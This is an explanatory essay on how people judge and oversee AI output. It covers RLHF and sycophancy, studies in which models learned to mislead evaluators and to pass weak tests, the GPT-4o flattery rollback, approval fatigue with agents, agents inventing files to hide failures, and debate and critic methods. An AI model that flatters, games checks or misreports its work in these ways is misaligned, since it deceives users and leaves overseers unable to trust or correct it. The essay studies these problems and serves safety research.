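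Raters have weaknesses too. Unlike the person who typed a query, they have to guess what it meant. They also can't read everything, so researchers who build test collections usually have them judge only the most promising pages and count the rest as irrelevant. A new engine then gets no credit for finding a good page that nobody has rated.

Language models could rate far more pages than people can, at much lower cost. *Who Determines What Is Relevant?*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, cites studies in which the models' ratings often agreed with people's. In one, by Faggioli and colleagues, both sets of ratings also ranked competing search systems in a similar order, and that ranking is what a company choosing between systems most needs to know.

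The column nevertheless argues against removing people. A language model may favour answers from a system built on the same or a similar model. It may also give a high rating to a page that is on topic but false, such as one claiming that lemons cure cancer. And if models learn from web pages that other models wrote and rated, their ratings could converge on an idea of relevance that makes little sense to the people searching.

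Evidence that human and language model ratings usually agree does not settle the first objection. Suppose people would score one search system at 70 and its rival at 72, but the language model adds 5 points to the first system because it also writes that system's answers. The worse system would then win by 75 to 72, though agreement across twenty systems might barely change.

The objection about false pages has probably weakened, because the column's evidence dates from 2023 and models have improved greatly since. The objection about favouritism may still hold, because a better model could still prefer its own style. The column suggests a compromise that seems sensible, in which language models rate most results and people rate the ones on which several models disagree. A company would still need people to check some of the ratings on which the models agree, in case the models share a mistake.

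### Training a language model on approval

Developers use human choices to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The usual version has three steps:

1. People see two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply people will choose.
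3. They adjust the language model so that it writes replies with higher scores, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how the third step can magnify a small bias from the first. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the most common kind of reward model, if one reply scores d points more than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If people prefer one reply 60 percent of the time, the gap is therefore about 0.41 points. An idealised version of training multiplies each reply's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the training.

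Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time and corrects it 80 percent of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β, and if they prefer the correction that often, training divides the odds by the same factor.

| Strength of training (β) | Model agrees, if raters lean towards agreement | Model agrees, if raters lean towards correction |
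|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training on raters' approval can turn a slight preference among them into something the model does nearly every time. This works well when the preference is sound, but makes the model worse when it isn't. Raters who favor a false belief have little effect if the model almost never agreed with it before training, because there is little agreement to amplify.

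Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on about 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers also had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others.

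The reward models favoured correction on most questions. But the replies were somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model which side to take. Companies' private reward models may also behave differently.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 points would keep agreement at 20 percent however strong the training was. They prove that their penalty prevents training from increasing such agreement with the least possible change to the trained model. They have not trained a model with it, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires software that can recognise agreement with a false belief, and a model might learn to agree in ways the software misses.

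Training can exploit weaknesses other than flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average and still be a poor target, because training pushes the system toward replies whose scores are too high. Developers call this reward hacking, and it typically produces replies that are repetitive, long-winded or exaggerated in style.

### More right answers and more convincing wrong ones

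Training on approval can both improve a system and make its errors harder to catch. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 600 of them correctly, and a judge accepts all the right answers and 120 of the wrong ones. Developers then train the model to avoid the 280 answers the judge rejected. It learns to answer 180 of those questions correctly. On another 60, it learns to give wrong answers that the judge accepts. Both kinds of answer get the same reward because the judge accepts them.

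The model is now right 78 percent of the time, up from 60. But the judge, though as careful as before, catches only 40 of its 220 errors, or 18 percent, down from 70 percent. As a result, the judge accepts 180 wrong answers, up from 120.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in small language models. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In another, it wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either a reward model built for the task or a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot replies.

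| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward built for the task | 6 points | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general reward | 9 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 14 points | 30% | 48% |

Training rarely made the models more correct. They learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model's reward depended on passing two simple tests, and it learned to write tangled programs that passed the few tests evaluators thought of but failed more thorough ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less.

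*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, disputes how much the experiment shows about normal training. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 87 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. The model therefore had no way to learn which answers were right and could only learn to make its answers convincing.

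The critics reran the training with the general reward, using a newer model and full passages. The model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, while in the original experiment it had stayed around 50 percent. When they restored the short passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

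Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real reviewers don't have time to read a long document for every answer.

The critics seem right that the figures exaggerate what a well-run company should expect. But the experiment is useful evidence about a narrower case, in which whoever gives the reward can't tell whether an answer is right. That case is common enough, since people often rate answers about documents they haven't read.

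### Feedback from chatbot users

The clearest example from a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

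OpenAI had trained GPT-4o with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Because it changed several things at once, nobody can say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

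The test results before release had looked good, partly because the tests relied on similar judgments. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users and measured, among other things, how often they gave it a thumbs-up. If users reward flattery, such a test makes a flattering model look like an improvement. Some of the company's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users liked it. The company later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold back a model over concerns about its behaviour even when the user data looked good.

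Meta ran a more controlled experiment, which Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of its chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to a model trained without the heart reward, one trained with a small weight on it, or one trained with three times that weight.

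| | No heart reward | Small weight | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to a friendly farewell, so the models learned to say goodbye. With the larger weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply while the user was still talking. The researchers did not see this with the small weight, though both trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The 28 percent gain is only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, which users seldom like.

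Han and colleagues limited the damage by trying several weights and watching for odd behaviour. They suggest it might be better to reward hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. That would discourage needless goodbyes, but the helpfulness score itself comes from human preferences.

### Why companies still learn from users

Despite these problems, companies still have reason to use feedback from their users. Clicks improved the scientific search engine, and Joachims and colleagues cite earlier work in which clicks and other behaviour, such as reading time, made real web search engines significantly more accurate. OpenAI still considers user ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators following a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want.

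Users' own reactions can also be a better guide than a model that predicts them. In live tests of a video recommendation system described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), training on direct user feedback raised watch time by 0.61 percent, while training with a reward model raised it by 0.54 percent. The difference is small, and watch time doesn't measure whether people were glad they had watched.

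A search engine that learns from clicks can only reorder pages that other people have written, so it can promote a misleading page but can't write one. A language model can produce whatever wording wins approval, so training can exploit a judge's weaknesses in many more ways. Search is only partly protected, because website owners also learn which titles attract clicks.

A human judge therefore filters errors best when developers have not trained the system against that judge's weaknesses. Chatbot users rarely meet this condition fully, because they tend to like and overlook much the same things as the people whose choices trained the model. Developers can come closer by rewarding correctness directly where they can measure it, as with code and thorough tests. They can also keep some checks out of training, for example by giving a few experts plenty of time and the full sources, and never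 using their verdicts as a reward. Even then, if a company tries fifty versions of a model and releases the one those experts like best, it is selecting for whatever the experts miss.

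## Does human review still work for official decisions and for AI agents that act?

Someone who picks a bad search result wastes a little of their own time and can go back to the list. A caseworker at a welfare office may have to confirm or reject a system's flag that a family's housing benefit is a mistake. The user of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as email or a file system, may have to decide whether to let it delete a folder. In both cases, a person still checks the output before anything happens, but without much of what makes search results easy to judge.

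| | Web search | Welfare decision | Agent changing files |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | About ten candidates | One recommendation | One proposed action at a time |
| Who suffers from a false acceptance | The judge | The claimant | The user and anyone else who needs the files |
| When the error comes to light | Often within a minute | Weeks later, if the claimant appeals | When someone next needs the file |
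| How to reverse it | Go back and click again | Win an appeal | Restore a backup, if there is one |

A caseworker who approves a wrong recommendation may never learn of the mistake. Suppose the system recommends stopping 1,000 payments, 200 of them wrongly, and caseworkers reject half of the wrong recommendations and none of the right ones. The office then stops 900 payments, 100 of them wrongly. If 30 of those 100 families appeal and win, the office sees 30 mistakes in 900 decisions, or about 3 percent, when the true rate is about 11 percent. The other 70 families go without the money. Errors in a claimant's favour are even harder to detect, because few people appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received.

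### What European law requires

European law relies on such reviewers all the same. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

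1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

Article 14 names a particular psychological bias, which is unusual for a law, but it only requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of it, and awareness may not help much. In the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, a general warning had no effect, while knowing where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors. The article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, though a regulator could argue that oversight isn't "effective" if it misses most errors, and could ask a provider to test this with planted errors.

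A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person accepts 20 percent of false matches and their errors are independent, both accept only 4 percent. But two people comparing the same pair of similar faces are likely to make the same mistake. If the second person accepts half of the false matches that the first accepted, 10 percent get through. The EU or a member state can waive the rule by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate there, although a false match in those fields can do great harm.

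Article 14 does not yet apply. The EU had planned to enforce most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier. It postponed the rules for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems built into other products have until 2 August 2028. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards that turn the law into working procedures, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

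### Testing reviewers on decisions about people

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by European Commission researchers, tested whether human reviewers stop a biased system from discriminating. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They trained AI models on the results to predict how well a person would do, based on facts such as age, education and income. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking made 12 choices, each between two of these people, and earned more if they chose people who had done well.

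About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the fair AI as the generic one. Without AI, they tended to prefer women to men and Germans to Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce their preference for Germans.

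However, the professionals did not follow the AI closely. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The distinction makes little difference to applicants, because advice that changes only one choice in twenty, always in the same direction, still changes 500 out of 10,000 hiring decisions.

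The experiment greatly simplified hiring, and it paid people to follow the generic AI because that AI predicted performance well. Real employers may create similar pressure. In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

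The grading experiment that the Social Science Research Council summarised shows how reviewers treat an error that would harm someone else. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of schoolwork already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were right. In one version, four were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the other, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

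When the mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they believed a colleague had given it and 1.6 if they believed an AI had. The second error is 14 percent larger, or 22 percent after the statistical adjustment used for the figure mentioned earlier. When the mark was too high, they were off by 1.8 to 1.9 points, whoever they believed had given it.

The AI label therefore matters less than how little the teachers corrected. Even with a list of the right answers, they left roughly half or more of a three-point error in place, whoever they were told had made it. Some may have had their own reasons for a middling mark, such as rewarding effort. No real pupil received these marks, and teachers seldom have such a list when marking, so Goulas and colleagues caution that teachers at work might defer to an AI more or less than these did.

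Their explanation for the label's effect is doubtful. They argue that teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand because the teachers saw it as competent, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. These comparisons are uncertain, but they give employers no reason to assume that their keenest users of AI are their best reviewers.

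One remedy is for officials to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This did not help Schlicker's participants, some of whom switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But in the randomised experiment reported in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, deciding first made trainee teachers less likely to follow misleading recommendations, each of which contained one central teaching error in professional prose. Officials who write down their decisions first also create a record of how often the AI changes their minds, and in which direction.

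### Who takes the blame

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that policies requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. He also found that, by assuming people can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Officials can answer any objection by promising that a person will make the final decision, which gives the public a false sense of security.

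The reviewer is also a convenient person to blame. Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a mistaken match from face recognition software. A city can blame the detectives for trusting such a match, which draws attention away from the decision to buy the software and use it that way.

Reviewers often lack the time to do better. In *Green*, Hindi (2025) reports that Green said in 2025 that many have tight schedules and a lot of cases. A caseworker with 60 flags to review in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each, which may not be enough to phone the family and ask about an unexplained payment.

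Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and present evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine the agency's justification and reject it. Some agencies could probably pass this test, since people in the experiment on default judgments caught most of the assistant's errors by checking one stated requirement at a time. But the agency would have to repeat the test, because the system and its reviewers' habits can change after approval.

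*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system may be blamed when it fails, even if they had little control over it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, the person who takes the blame protects the system at their own expense.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had made a serious mistake. However, the control room had no gauge that directly measured the cooling water, so they had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The accident had begun with a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks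 while the managers kept the reactor running.

The operators were in charge, but they could not see the information they needed to judge well. A caseworker who sees a risk score without the records behind it is in a similar position. Elish's examples are famous accidents, so they don't show how often people are blamed unfairly. Some reviewers do deserve blame, such as a lawyer who files invented cases that could have been looked up in minutes. It seems fair to hold reviewers responsible only if they had the information, time and authority to reach a different decision.

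Responsibility is still in dispute for a far worse event, a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. Newsweek described the strike in November in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played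 in the strike. Even if a person approved the target, they may not have been able to check it well. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked at once, so the pace alone isn't enough to tell how much time each target got.

### The case for a human decision

Many governments have endorsed a right to a human decision, under which a person with final authority can review important decisions made by an algorithm, such as refusing a home loan. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing.

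Some defenders of the right justify it on grounds other than accuracy. An announcement for a University of Oxford talk lists human dignity as the first of three possible grounds. On that ground, a family who may lose their home are owed a decision by someone who can listen to them and answer for the result, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* gives this right as an example of the new human rights that the legal philosopher John Tasioulas is developing for an age of AI.

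Another argument is that a person can take account of circumstances that no rule foresaw. In comments to Goulas and colleagues, one of the Greek teachers asked whether an AI could allow for a pupil's illness, or for lessons lost because a teacher was away. Another asked how to mark a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. But people can misuse this freedom. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment also thought they could assess an applicant's particular situation better than an AI, yet they overrode its advice partly to suit their own preferences about gender and nationality.

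In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) considers several arguments for that right, including accuracy and dignity, and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts". Adams-Prassl would still protect human agency, but through additional or different legal mechanisms.

The dignity argument seems to hold despite the evidence about missed errors, but it does not justify the kind of review that many offices provide, because an official who clicks "confirm" without reading the file has not listened to anyone. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* suggests that observers may distinguish a reviewer who evaluates a recommendation from one who merely confirms it, and recommends that policies do the same. The study changed several features of its scenarios at once, so its results can't show which ones people responded to.

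An office could get more from the same working hours by concentrating them on fewer cases. If caseworkers have 100 hours for 1,000 flags, they can spend six minutes on each. If 50 families object, the same 100 hours could instead give each family a two-hour hearing with someone who has the power to decide afresh. The hearings do more for dignity, and probably for accuracy in those 50 cases. But they do nothing for people like the 70 families in the earlier example who never appealed. The office would therefore also have to examine a random sample of the other cases just as thoroughly, and make sure that the system was accurate enough to run without a check on every case.

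Banks (2026) adds in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on how reviewers work with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. For example, an AI that sounds certain may discourage a caseworker from asking a colleague for advice. This argument comes from sociology and has not been tested as a remedy, but it covers these working relationships, which the experiments leave out because their participants mostly judged alone.

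### Asking for permission again and again

Users of AI agents face a similar problem many times an hour. Usually, the agent proposes a step, such as running a command or deleting a file, and the software shows an approval prompt and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. The user sees one proposal at a time but may need to know about earlier steps to judge it. For example, deleting a folder called "old" is harmless if the agent has already copied the contents, but may destroy files the user needs if the agent has only planned to copy them.

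In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi consider the objection that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The user has to follow a plan over many steps, remember what the agent has already done and foresee the consequences of each action, and agents work faster than people can read.

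People who receive prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compares them to hospital staff who run to every alarm on their first day but gradually stop responding because the patient is nearly always fine.

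Users can easily fall into the habit of approving every prompt. If 99 of 100 prompts are harmless, approving them all is right 99 percent of the time. Reading each one for 20 seconds would take 33 minutes and catch at most one bad action. If that action gets through, the damage may not show for days, so the user doesn't connect it with a careless click.

Even experienced people can trust an agent too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. But an agent's account of its work can be false. They also cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or by using a different source from the one the user had asked for. If an agent's developers count every approval as a success and train on it, they may reward plans that are easy to approve without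 reading.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them, because people get less practice at the work itself. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, since the operator has to step in just when the task is hardest. The possible loss of skill among Polish colonoscopy doctors fits the argument, but the evidence for agents is thin. Some of it is developers' own accounts, and a brain-activity study the paper cites involved people writing essays with a language model. Neither shows how a year of approving an agent's actions affects someone's judgment.

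### Making approvals fewer and easier to judge

One remedy is to ask for human approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action when agents work through long chains of steps. It recommends human decisions at set points instead, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps a day, 10 of which can't be undone, and gets 1 percent of each kind wrong. A user who gets a prompt for every step spends 10 seconds on each and catches a fifth of the errors, so an irreversible mistake gets through about every 12 or 13 days. If the software asks only about the 10 irreversible steps, the user may spend a minute on each and catch four fifths of the errors. An irreversible mistake then gets through about every 50 days.

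The user has to repair more of the reversible mistakes, 1.9 a day instead of about 1.5. But the prompts take 10 minutes a day instead of 33, so the user still saves time unless the average repair takes more than an hour.

These gains depend on the user paying more attention when prompts are rarer. If the user still catches only a fifth of the errors, just as many irreversible mistakes get through as before. The software must also identify which steps are irreversible. If it fails to prompt the user for two of the ten irreversible steps, a mistake gets through about every 28 days instead of every 50, which is still better than prompting for every step.

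Better still, the software can make more steps reversible. It can move deleted files to a holding folder for a month, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. The user can then reject an error with little harm, much as someone can leave a bad web page. But this only helps if the user notices the error in time, and colleagues may already have copied a wrong figure into other documents. Some actions, such as releasing private data to a stranger, can't be undone at all.

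For the steps that still need approval, a preview can make checking much quicker. Most people can't tell much from a command to delete every file that matches a pattern, but a message that the command will delete 214 files, three of them edited that morning, gives them something specific to question. The software should calculate these figures rather than rely on the agent's description, which could be wrong.

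Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the prompt before a consequential step could also show several options instead of one to accept or reject. If a disk is full, the agent might offer to compress old records, move them to cheaper storage or delete them, and show how much space each option would free. This restores some of the advantage of a shortlist, though all the options may share a mistake if the agent has misunderstood which records are old.

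Users can also review results instead of steps. The agent completes a whole task on a copy of the files, and the software then shows every change beside the original. Mitchell and colleagues call this batch review. The user judges something close to what they asked for and can discard the copy if it is bad. But a large batch can be as slow to check as a long piece of AI-written code, and one harmful change may go unnoticed among 200 good ones. The changed files also don't show everything the agent did, such as whether it sent any of them elsewhere. Batch review is therefore safest when the agent has no access to email, payments or other people's data while it works.

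The Singapore Consensus would let developers relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. The rarer an error has to be, the longer it takes to show that an agent is reliable enough. If an agent makes 300 independent decisions without a mistake, we can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent, because an agent with that rate would get through 300 decisions without a mistake only about 5 percent of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 decisions without a mistake. Someone also has to check those decisions properly, since a tired user's approvals don't show that the agent made no mistakes. A new version of the agent, or a new kind of task, may require new evidence.

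Companies are already moving away from having people approve each step. Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, said in April that the industry had moved from a defence strategy with a human in the loop to one that AI leads and humans oversee, according to Hembree. Amazon gives its agents narrow permissions and automatic safeguards. Brandwine describes agents that fixate on deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it. Explaining in the agent's instructions why this would cause an outage worked much better than forbidding it. But an agent may still ignore the explanation, so it also makes sense to deny it permission to delete the database.

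Amazon calls its approach "accountability end to end". It records which agent acted and on whose behalf, and that person remains responsible. If Brandwine's agent writes a script that causes an outage, Brandwine accepts the blame. As Hembree points out, Amazon also has a commercial interest in this approach, because its customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each step.

This could create another of Elish's crumple zones, in which a person no longer approves each step but is still held responsible for all of them. This is fair if that person chose what the agent may do, could test it first and can stop it. It is much less fair if an employer hands someone an agent, sets its permissions and demands more work than anyone could check. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore remove productivity targets that discourage careful review and choose an overseer who doesn't benefit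 from the approval.

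## What can be done when no person can judge the output unaided?

The remedies so far depend on a person being able to tell good output from bad, given enough time and information. The owner of the washing machine can see that a manual explains the error code, and a caseworker with a free afternoon can phone the family. But few people could judge a thousand-page proof even with a year to read it, and no single programmer can confirm that a program of several million lines has no serious fault.

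Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge AI output that is too difficult or too long to judge unaided. Developers need these methods for training too, because a system trained on human approval also learns from whatever its judges miss.

Output that is hard to produce can still be easy to check. A school timetable in which no teacher has to be in two rooms at once may take weeks to find, but a simple program can check it in a second. A forecast that a new drug will do no harm over twenty years is hard to both produce and check, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. A long proof is somewhere in between, because a specialist may find each step easy to check but there are too many steps to get through. The main methods of scalable oversight try to replace one impossible check with smaller ones that a person can manage.

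### An AI critic points and a person rules

In the simplest method, one AI system produces the output and another lists possible errors in it, with the location and reason for each. A person then checks each item and decides whether it is a real error. This helps because confirming an error is often much easier than finding it. A programmer might never notice that line 4,210 divides by the number of customers but, once shown the line, can see immediately that the number could be zero.

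The person also has to notice when the AI's assessment is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts review an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and with 10 percent of the correct assessments. They caught 51 percent of the errors in which the system reported something that wasn't there, but only 40 percent of those in which it missed something.

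Even a judge this fallible can gain a lot from a critic. Suppose a program has 100 errors and a reviewer working alone finds 30 of them. A critic finds 70 and also raises 30 false alarms. If the reviewer dismisses a tenth of the real errors and half the false alarms, 63 errors get fixed, more than twice as many as the reviewer found alone, and 15 things that weren't broken get changed. Of the 37 errors that remain, the critic missed 30 and the reviewer dismissed 7.

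AI critics can be better than untrained people at finding faults. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that tries out a planned behavioural experiment on simulated participants and then criticises the design. Raters gave the system's criticisms higher marks than people's on the 14 questions that both had criticised. But the people were paid online participants in a pilot study, and experienced researchers would be a harder comparison.

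Overall scores are a poor guide to whether a critic is useful, because two reviews can give a paper the same score for different reasons. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists therefore judged each criticism of a paper separately, assessing whether it was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A company could use the same three questions to choose a critic for its reviewers to work with.

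A shared critic may also make people's judgments more alike. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to prove much, and the four people could have agreed more closely because the critique was good. But if the critique had missed a fatal flaw, all four would probably have missed it too.

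Software can also help people judge without giving them a verdict. *ExCritique* (2026) presents a visual tool for examining many AI-written explanations at once. In a controlled study, people using it found more faulty explanations in a short session than people using a simpler tool.

### Two AI systems argue before a human judge

A person who hears only a critic's objections may not think of the reply to them. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments over several rounds. A person then decides which answer is right. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Spot checks can easily miss one wrong step in a long argument, but an opponent that finds the step can point it out, and the judge then has to check only that step.

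*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person first chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar topic in technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. In the main experiment, the judges then read a debate in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. About half the judges had started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

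The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. In another group, judges heard from a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy did not really change (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after).

Debate clearly corrected some people. But guessing would be right half the time, and only about 90 people judged these debates, so the final 57.6 percent doesn't show that they ended up better than guessing. The comparison is also unfair to the single adviser, which argued for the false statement about as often as for the true one. A real adviser would usually argue for the true statement.

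Several judges did better than one. When the researchers combined the judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves added nothing. When judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judgments were that confident.

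AI judges would be cheaper than people, but debate did not reliably help them. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent.

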